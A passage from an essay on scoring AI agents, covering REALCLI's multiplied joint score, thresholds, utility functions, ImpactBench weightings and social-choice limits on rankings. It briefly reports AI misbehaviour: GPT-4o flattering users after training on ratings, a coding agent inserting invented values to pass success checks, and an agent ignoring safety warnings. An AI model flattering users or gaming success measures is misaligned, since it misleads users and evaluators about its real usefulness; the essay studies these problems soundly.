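Multiplying scores penalises imbalance between them more than adding them does. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses multiplication to score agents that operate a computer through typed commands. Each agent attempts 101 tasks, in areas from data cleaning to security, first with complete instructions and then with a simulated user. The simulated user follows a script to reveal requirements gradually, change some of them and decide whether to authorise risky actions. A program checks the final result in both cases.

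An LLM judge also scores how the agent worked with the user. Each task contains six scenarios with checklists. The checklists have 1,658 items in all. In one scenario, the user casually requests a change that can't be undone, and the agent should ask for confirmation. In another, a command falsely reports that it has saved something, and the agent should check. About a third of the items require evidence from the computer itself, such as whether a backup exists. The judge is Claude Opus 4.8, which is also one of the models tested.

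Liu and colleagues turn these checks into a collaboration score in several steps:

1. The agent passes a scenario in a task only if it meets every applicable item on the checklist.
2. A scenario counts as 1 if the agent passes it in at least 75% of the tasks where it arises, and otherwise as 0.
3. The scenario results are averaged into 22 narrower scores, and these into five: understandability, steerability, observation and recovery, trust calibration, and safety.
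4. The collaboration score $S$ is the average of the five.

The joint score is this average multiplied by the success rate with the user, $R$:

$$J = R \times S$$

The benchmark covers eleven models, each in three harnesses. The best of the 33 combinations had a joint score of 37.6%:

| Model and harness | Success with user | Collaboration | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Terminus-2 | 62.4% | 60.2% | 37.6% |
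| Qwen3.8 Max, Codex | 61.2% | 57.5% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 62.4% | 43.1% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 49.5% | 17.1% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Terminus-2 | 54.5% | 14.6% | 8.0% |

Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have the same success rate in the first and third rows, but their joint scores are more than ten points apart. Not every published figure follows the formula. The model Hy3 in Codex has a success rate of 27.7% and a collaboration score of 2.0%, so its joint score should be about 0.6%, but the published score is 8.4%.

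The 75% threshold makes the collaboration score hard to interpret. An agent that passed every scenario 74% of the time would score zero, while one that passed 75% of the time would get full marks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero for safety in two of the harnesses, and Liu and colleagues describe it as actively ignoring safety warnings. But the zero shows only that it fell short of 75% on every safety scenario, and it might still have handled many individual cases correctly.

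Liu and colleagues' joint score multiplies success by collaboration. They say high success can't compensate for poor collaboration, but it partly can unless the collaboration score is zero. For example, an agent with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 gets the same product as one with 0.6 and 0.6.

A more serious problem is that multiplying two averages hides whether the same tasks went well on both. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 tasks and works well with the user in 50. If these are the same tasks, the user gets 50 in which everything went well. If they are different tasks, the user gets none. The product is 0.25 either way. In general, if $p$ is the share of tasks that succeed and $q$ is the share with good collaboration, the share with both can lie anywhere in this range:

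$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(p, q)$$

The share of tasks with both success and collaboration equals $p \times q$ only if the two are unrelated across tasks. Even if they were unrelated, the product would not give this share in *REALCLI*, because the thresholds mean that $S$ is not a share of tasks.

Liu and colleagues report one figure for individual runs. The agent missed at least one applicable collaboration check in 91.0% of the successful runs with a user. The eleven models had an average success rate of 46.8% in the Claude Code harness. If the 91.0% refers to those runs, the agent succeeded and passed every applicable check in only about 4% of them, whereas the average joint score for the same models was 16.5%.

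The 4% comes from a very strict measure, since a single missed check rules out a run. But a user can understand what the figure means, and an evaluator who has already scored every run can calculate it with almost no extra work.

Multiplying the airline's scores gives 0.27 for version A and 0.51 for version B. The range above is more informative here because success and behaviour are both shares of conversations. Version A got the booking right and kept every rule in 40% to 50% of conversations, and version B did so in 60% to 75%. So B met both standards in more conversations than A, no matter how the failures overlapped.

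### Setting minimum requirements

Some faults are so serious that strengths elsewhere should not make up for them. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) describes "fatal turns", single exchanges that make a whole conversation defective. A fatal turn barely changes an average over all the exchanges.

With minimum requirements, the evaluator sets a threshold $c_j$ for each score $x_j$ and accepts an agent only if it meets them all:

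$$x_j \ge c_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

The evaluator can then rank the accepted agents on success or on a weighted sum. If the airline requires at least 0.80 for behaviour, it rejects version A, however many bookings A gets right. If it requires 0.80 for success, it rejects B. If it requires both, neither version is acceptable, and the airline should keep its human staff while the developers improve one of them. A weighted sum alone would rank one version first even if both were unfit to use.

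Requirements work best when each one covers a specific fault. With a single threshold on the whole behaviour score, an agent that leaks another passenger's details could still pass by confirming every change. The airline should set separate limits for leaks and for missing confirmations.

Thresholds also make small measurement errors matter more. An agent that keeps the rules in 85% of conversations has about a 12% chance of falling below 80% in a test of 50 conversations. Limits on rare faults require much larger tests. To be 95% confident that an agent leaks data in fewer than 1% of conversations, an evaluator needs about 300 conversations without a leak.

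A related method ranks agents by their lowest score. Version A's lowest is 0.50 and version B's is 0.75, so B ranks higher. But this method requires the scores to be comparable, and it's not clear that getting 75% of bookings right is worse than an experience score of 0.80. The ranking also depends only on the lowest score, so an agent with 0.76 on all three would beat one with 0.75 for success and 0.99 for the other two. Separate thresholds don't require comparable scores, because the airline can set each threshold in the units of the score it applies to.

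### Reporting a profile with no total

An evaluator can also publish the separate scores and leave readers to weigh them. *REALCLI* shows what a total can hide. In the Terminus-2 harness, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 had the same success rate with a user, 47.5%, and fairly similar joint scores of 9.1% and 11.6%. Their collaboration profiles were quite different:

| | Understandability | Steerability | Observation and recovery | Trust calibration | Safety |
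|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 30 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 20 | 33 | 23 | 10 |

A developer who follows every step might prefer Sol, which made its work clearer and took direction better. Someone who leaves the agent alone with important files has more reason to choose Kimi, although its safety score is also poor.

Sometimes one agent is at least as good as another on every score, so a buyer can choose between them without setting any weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came close to this in the Claude Code harness, where it equalled or beat Claude Opus 5 on all five collaboration scores and had a success rate only one point lower. A buyer would have to give success rate a very large weight to prefer Opus 5 in this harness.

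Clear cases become rarer as evaluators add scores. If the scores were unrelated, the chance that one of two agents would lead on all $k$ of them would be:

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

If the scores were independent and two agents were equally likely to lead on each, the chance that one agent would lead on all of them would be 25% for three scores and about 6% for five. The real chance is higher, since better agents tend to do better on several measures at once, but reporting many separate scores will still often leave it unclear which agent to choose. It also lets developers advertise whichever score their own agent leads on.

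### When one agent must be chosen

An airline that can put only one agent on its website has to make the trade-off. If it picks version A after looking at the profile, it has acted as if success deserved at least 57% of the weight in a weighted sum. Writing the weights down before the test lets colleagues challenge them and makes it harder for a manager to adjust them to favour a preferred supplier. A developer who compares hundreds of versions automatically also needs a rule that gives the same answer every time, and the simplest is to rank the versions by a single score.

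This is a good argument for calculating a total, but not for publishing it alone, because reasonable totals can rank models differently. Liu and colleagues' headline average for each model combines its success without a user, its success with a user and its joint score, so it counts success three times. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes second on this average with 45.6%, ahead of Qwen3.8 Max with 42.7%. On the joint score alone, calculated from the same runs, Qwen comes second with 25.7%, and DeepSeek has 21.9%.

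The airline can get most of the benefit of a single number by first rejecting any agent that breaks a firm limit, then comparing the rest with a weighted sum and reporting the weight at which the winner changes. People who disagree about the weights may still agree on the winner. For example, a manager who gives success 40% of the weight and one who gives it 55% would both choose version B. They need to settle their disagreement, including whose preferences the weights should represent, only if one of them would give success more than 57%.

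## Why the utility of an agent's work is hard to define

A set of weights is a simple version of a *utility*, a function that gives each possible course of events one number for how good it is. In AI research, the idea is a standard way to define what an agent should achieve. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, write it as:

$$U: \mathbf{X}^{\mathbf{T}} \to \mathbb{R}$$

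Here $\mathbf{X}$ is the set of states that the agent's environment can be in, and $\mathbf{X}^{\mathbf{T}}$ is the set of possible histories, each a complete sequence of states over time. An agent $f$ acting in an environment $E$ produces one history, $\text{effects}(f, E)$. If the agent may have to work in any of several environments, its value is the average utility of the histories it would produce, with each environment weighted by its probability $p(E)$:

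$$V(f, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(\text{effects}(f, E))$$

Because the utility depends on the whole history, two runs that end with the same booking can have different utilities if the agent asked for the customer's confirmation in only one of them. The customer is part of the environment, so their frustration can also affect the utility, provided that the description of each state includes it. If each minute of delay lowers the utility by $c$, then taking the same action at time $t_2$ instead of $t_1$ lowers it by $c(t_2 - t_1)$. The value of $c$ is much larger for a customer at the departure gate than for one planning next summer's holiday.

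A utility function can in principle combine task success, behaviour and human experience into one number, but Russell and Subramanian take that function as given. It defines the designer's problem and is external to the agent, which need not represent it. One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters accurately while rejecting few of them and avoiding jams. Even for this machine, someone has to decide how many rejected letters are as bad as one jam. The designer of an airline agent also has to find out what the customer wants, which the customer may not know yet.

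### Preferences that are unstated or change during the work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser under a person's supervision. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. The ticket price varied from day to day, so the task had no single right answer. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price.

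Other participants revised their goals after seeing results. Some added items to a food order once they saw the menu, and some wanted the output in a new format. One asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, got five of the six, and decided that this was "probably good enough". A benchmark with an answer fixed in advance would have counted this result as a failure. The researchers adjusted their criteria for a correct answer whenever a participant changed the request.

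The user's final verdict can't safely replace a fixed answer, though. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. A satisfaction rating can't distinguish a user who knowingly accepts an estimate, which is a preference, from one who accepts it by mistake. In a later study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people a display that listed the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The first study shows that goals can shift during the work, but not how often they do, since it had 12 participants and its tasks were chosen partly because they caused errors.

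*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel agents, gives its simulated users preferences of four kinds:

- *Hard underspecified* preferences exist from the start, but the user reveals them only when asked. A shoe size is an example.
- *Soft* preferences are ones the user can do without, so an agent that fails to meet them gets partial credit.
- *Unachievable* preferences can't be met, as when a colour is out of stock. The user accepts an alternative once the agent explains the problem.
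- *Triggered* preferences don't exist until the agent mentions something relevant, such as a running shoe with a carbon-fibre plate.

For shopping, let $G$ be 1 if the purchase meets the user's basic goal, such as getting a pair of running shoes, and 0 if it doesn't. If the user has $n$ preferences and the purchase meets them to degrees $r_1, \dots, r_n$, each between 0 and 1, the score is:

$$\text{Score} = G \times \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n}{n}$$

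The strongest of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, scored 0.80 on hard underspecified preferences in the shopping tasks but only 0.23 on triggered ones. In the travel tasks, its lowest score was 0.61, on unachievable preferences.

The formula gives every preference the same weight, even when some matter much more than others. In one scenario, a shopper with lactose intolerance and gluten sensitivity wants a strawberry protein powder that is free of dairy, gluten and genetically modified ingredients, comes in a 19-serving pack and costs no more than $45. A powder that contains milk but meets the other five preferences would make the shopper ill, yet it scores $5/6$, or 0.83, the same as a powder whose only fault is its pack size.

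Scoring triggered preferences also involves a value judgement. An agent loses marks for failing to mention a feature that the shopper didn't know about but would have wanted. This makes sense if people choose better when they know their options. But salespeople also create wants, and someone who would have been happy with ordinary running shoes may regret paying extra for the carbon-fibre plate. The evaluator has to decide whether to judge the purchase by what the shopper wanted before or after talking to the agent.

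### Whose utility counts

People other than the customer also have an interest in the result. The airline pays for the agent and sets its policy, and other passengers want the agent to keep their details private. These interests can conflict. If the agent waives a $100 fee, the customer gains $100 at the airline's expense, and whether the waiver is better overall depends on how much $100 matters to each.

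Customers also differ, as the personas in PersonaCUABench did when they wanted the same task done. An average over customers can hide which ones the agent fails. In the *τ-bench* study with real people, the agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. Someone who cares only about the total number of correct bookings would not want an airline to choose an agent with a slightly lower average success rate and no such gap, but someone who judges a system by how it treats the worst-off group, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed for social institutions, probably would.

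In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) argue that leaderboards, which publicly rank models on a benchmark, are a poor guide to what any particular user would gain from a model. A leaderboard rewards better accuracy only if it moves the model up the ranking, and usually ignores the cost of running the model. In their example, a simple model gets 78% of answers right, a somewhat larger one 81% and the best one 92%. Many people might want a small, cheap model that gets 85% right, but the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build it. Similarly, a leaderboard that ranked airline agents by task success would not reward one that halved customers' waiting time without completing more tasks.

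Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no ranking can satisfy everyone, because people trade accuracy against cost differently. Their argument needs only weak assumptions about what people want, mainly that nobody minds a model being more accurate or cheaper if everything else stays the same. They also acknowledge that developers built smaller models despite the leaderboards, because users valued them. So developers respond to demand for useful products as well as to what evaluators measure.

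### Weights have no neutral source

An evaluator who uses equal weights because they look fair still has to choose what to weight equally. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses 809 measures of a chatbot's effect on its users, taken from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 test for a helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 test whether the model avoids a harmful one, such as undermining the user's other relationships. For each measure, a simulated user had six conversations with each of ten models, three as a teenager and three as an adult, for a total of 48,540 conversations. The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the others.

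The headline results give every conversation the same weight. On that basis, two of the benchmarks supply 183 of the 349 measures of harm and therefore more than half the weight. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also calculated results with every benchmark weighted equally, which reduces the share of those two to 8%. The table shows how often the five leading models avoided harmful behaviour, with their ranks in brackets:

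| Model | Conversations weighted equally | Benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1) | 63.3% (1) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2) | 58.5% (4) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3) | 58.6% (3) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4) | 59.3% (2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5) | 55.9% (5) |

Luna drops from second to fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 rises from fourth to second. But less than one point separates second place from fourth when the benchmarks are weighted equally, so the change mostly affects models that are nearly tied. The first and last of the ten models keep their places, and the order for helpful behaviour doesn't change. Models that did well on helpful behaviour also tended to do well at avoiding harm, which limits how much the weights can matter.

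Someone with a particular use in mind, such as writing a novel, may need a different ranking from the overall one. GLM-5.2 came ninth of ten for helpful behaviour overall but first on a benchmark of support for creative work, where it passed 90.6% of conversations.

The results also depend on who judges them. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, although both were among the ten models tested. Outside experts checked a small sample, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases.

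### Letting the measures vote

Letting each measure vote, in the hope of avoiding a choice of weights, has problems of its own. Researchers in *social choice theory*, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, have long known about them. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat models as candidates and tasks as voters. They call benchmarks *cardinal* if they average the models' scores and *ordinal* if they use only the models' rank on each task.

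For ordinal benchmarks, they apply a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. If there are at least three models, no method of producing a consistent overall ranking can meet all these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If one model ranks above another on every task, it also does so overall.
- No single task dictates the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other on each task, and not on which other models take part.

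A common ordinal method ranks models by how often they beat other models, and it breaks the last condition. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, nine tasks rank three models, and then a fourth model joins:

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order of four models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. After model 4 joins, model 2 leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16, although the first three models are still in the same order on every task. (The paper lists 17 wins for model 1, a slip that doesn't affect the order.) An airline that used this method could change its choice between versions A and B because another supplier had entered the test.

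The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum of scores. If the weights and scales are fixed, adding a third agent can't change the order of A and B. Under PARADISE, a third agent can change the order because the scales depend on the average and spread of the whole sample. A sum also requires comparable scores, because scores that differ more between agents have more influence on the total. Zhang and Hardt demonstrate this by adding random labels to some tasks. Replacing half the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions with random answers shrinks a ten-point lead to about five points. The better model is still ahead on that task, but the task has half as much influence on the average.

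Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more such irrelevant changes could alter the overall ranking. They looked for the largest possible change, so their results describe the worst case rather than how much a ranking usually changes. The voters in their analysis are tasks, so the result does not directly apply to disagreements between customers and airlines.

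Real measures don't produce every possible combination of rankings either. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats measures of accuracy and efficiency as voters that rank older language models in 57 subjects. Majority voting can produce a circular ranking. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. But the majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of the combinations of models, measures and subjects tested.

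The ranking was more consistent when the measures gave similar results. It was consistent in 99.94% of cases with two accuracy measures and one efficiency measure, but in only 80.84% with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures. The accuracy measures were nearly identical, so two of them together could outweigh efficiency almost every time. An airline could get similar agreement by counting task success twice, which would give it more weight.

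When the votes form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group of models in which every member beats every model outside it. The evaluator then chooses from the shortlist according to the application's priorities. This is sensible, but it relies on the value judgements that voting was supposed to avoid.

### Momentary satisfaction and lasting benefit

Some of the failures in *ImpactBench* would probably have pleased the user at the time. A simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's ideas, but when the student pressed, it supplied the thesis, the outline and an entire essay. Learning and skill development had the lowest scores of the 14 areas that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues examined. The models showed the helpful behaviour in 45.9% of the relevant conversations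 and avoided the harmful behaviour in 16.3%. These figures don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users had instructions to push for them.

A utility over whole histories can account for an exam the student fails months later, but an evaluator whose record ends with the chat has no evidence about that exam. *ImpactBench* doesn't provide such evidence either, because its conversations last at most six turns and it scores behaviour that experts expect to help or harm people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their measures without its users becoming better learners or less dependent on AI. A more direct test would randomly assign students to different agents and examine them weeks later without AI.

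Even a perfect study of this kind would not settle how much the later benefit should count. In another conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help deciding whether to move for a new job. The user grew impatient with conditional advice, and the model eventually replied, "Turn down this offer." The researchers treat this as a failure because the model took over the user's decision. But an adult who has thought about a job for weeks may reasonably want a blunt opinion. A teacher has good grounds to overrule a student who wants a finished essay, because the assignment exists to help the student learn, but the developer of a general chatbot has weaker grounds to overrule an adult who wants a direct answer.

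### What happens when developers optimise a measure

Training a model on users' immediate approval can widen the gap between what pleases people and what is good for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Before release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the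 model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. A separate test of behaviour might have caught the problem. OpenAI's account doesn't prove that the ratings were the main cause, since it reported no experiment separating their effect from that of the other changes. But OpenAI had a strong incentive to play down its mistake, so its admission that it gave users' approval too much weight is fairly strong evidence.

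A measure can mislead even if nobody trains a model on it. Suppose the measured score $M$ is the true utility $U$ plus an unrelated error $\varepsilon$, and both are normally distributed around zero. Then the expected utility of a version with score $m$ is:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, m$$

If utility and measurement error vary equally across versions of an agent, a version that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points better. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of a hundred versions is therefore partly selecting for luck. Training can do more damage because it can increase the error directly. A model that learns to flatter gets higher ratings without becoming more useful, so ratings no longer predict usefulness as they did before.

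The coding agent that inserted invented values into a file showed that success scores have the same weakness. A test for flattery would have it too, once developers trained models to pass it. Keeping some measures out of training, as with simulated users, makes it easier to notice when a score rises but the agent doesn't improve.

### Possible replies

The weights could come from the people affected. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking users what they would pay for an improvement, such as cutting a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. Another option is to infer users' preferences from the models they use. Prices put different benefits in a common unit, but they give rich customers more influence, and customers can't sensibly price protection from errors they never notice. Inferring preferences from use has a similar problem, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge, because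 people may choose a model without complete information. Neither method accounts for the preferences of the other passengers whose data the agent handles. Still, rough weights can be enough, since people who disagree about the exact weights may favour the same agent, as with versions A and B.

Another reply is to set firm limits on the worst faults and leave the other trade-offs open. People can agree that an agent must not charge a customer without permission even if they disagree about how to weigh speed against price. This makes limits the best way to protect people who have no say in which agent the airline uses. Setting limits still requires judgement, because no test can show that an agent never leaks data, and someone has to decide how small the risk must be. Limits also don't help the airline choose among the agents that meet them.

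Evaluators can also publish the measures separately and let readers apply their own weights. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose a leaderboard on which users can adjust the weights and filter out models that don't meet their requirements. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues likewise say that they don't impose a single weighting. Yet their summary label for each model begins with an overall grade, a B− for GPT-5.6 Luna (0.71) and a C+ for Claude Sonnet 5 (0.69). These scores match the share of all conversations that each model passed. Helpful behaviour therefore gets 57% of the weight, apparently only because 460 of the 809 measures test for it.

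Adjustable weights help an airline choose a supplier, but they are much less useful to its passengers, who have to use whichever agent the airline chooses. If passengers and managers would rank the agents differently, publishing the scores reveals the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

### Whether a success score avoids the problem

An airline that chooses its agent by success rate alone still makes these decisions, because it gives success all the weight and behaviour and experience none. It also accepts the benchmark's weighting of tasks. In Russell and Subramanian's formula, $p(E)$ is the probability of each environment, and an ordinary success rate sets it to $1/N$ for each of the benchmark's $N$ tasks.

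Suppose an airline is comparing two agents. The first succeeds at 90% of rebookings and 50% of refunds, and the second at 70% and 80%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the second agent leads by 75% to 70%. If 80% of the airline's requests are rebookings and the rest are refunds, the first leads by 82% to 72%. The airline can correct for this by counting its requests. Deciding whether a failed refund is worse than a failed rebooking is harder, because the airline can't settle that by counting.

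The definition of success can also favour one side in a conflict. In *τ-bench*, for example, an agent fails the task if it grants a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. This is reasonable when an airline tests its own agent, but a consumer group that considered the policy unfair might define success differently.

A success rate measures how often an agent reached a specified result. It isn't meant to measure the utility of the agent's work, but it is useful information whatever the reader values, and it is easier to interpret than a composite score with arbitrary weights. Using the rate to decide which agent is better, however, requires a value judgement.

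Ignoring everything except task success and cost is sometimes easy to defend. A mathematician who asks an agent for a proof and can check it with a program may care about little except whether the proof is valid and what it cost. Customers who ask an airline's agent to change a flight also care whether the agent spends their money without permission. An airline that ranks agents only by success has implicitly decided that unauthorised spending doesn't matter.
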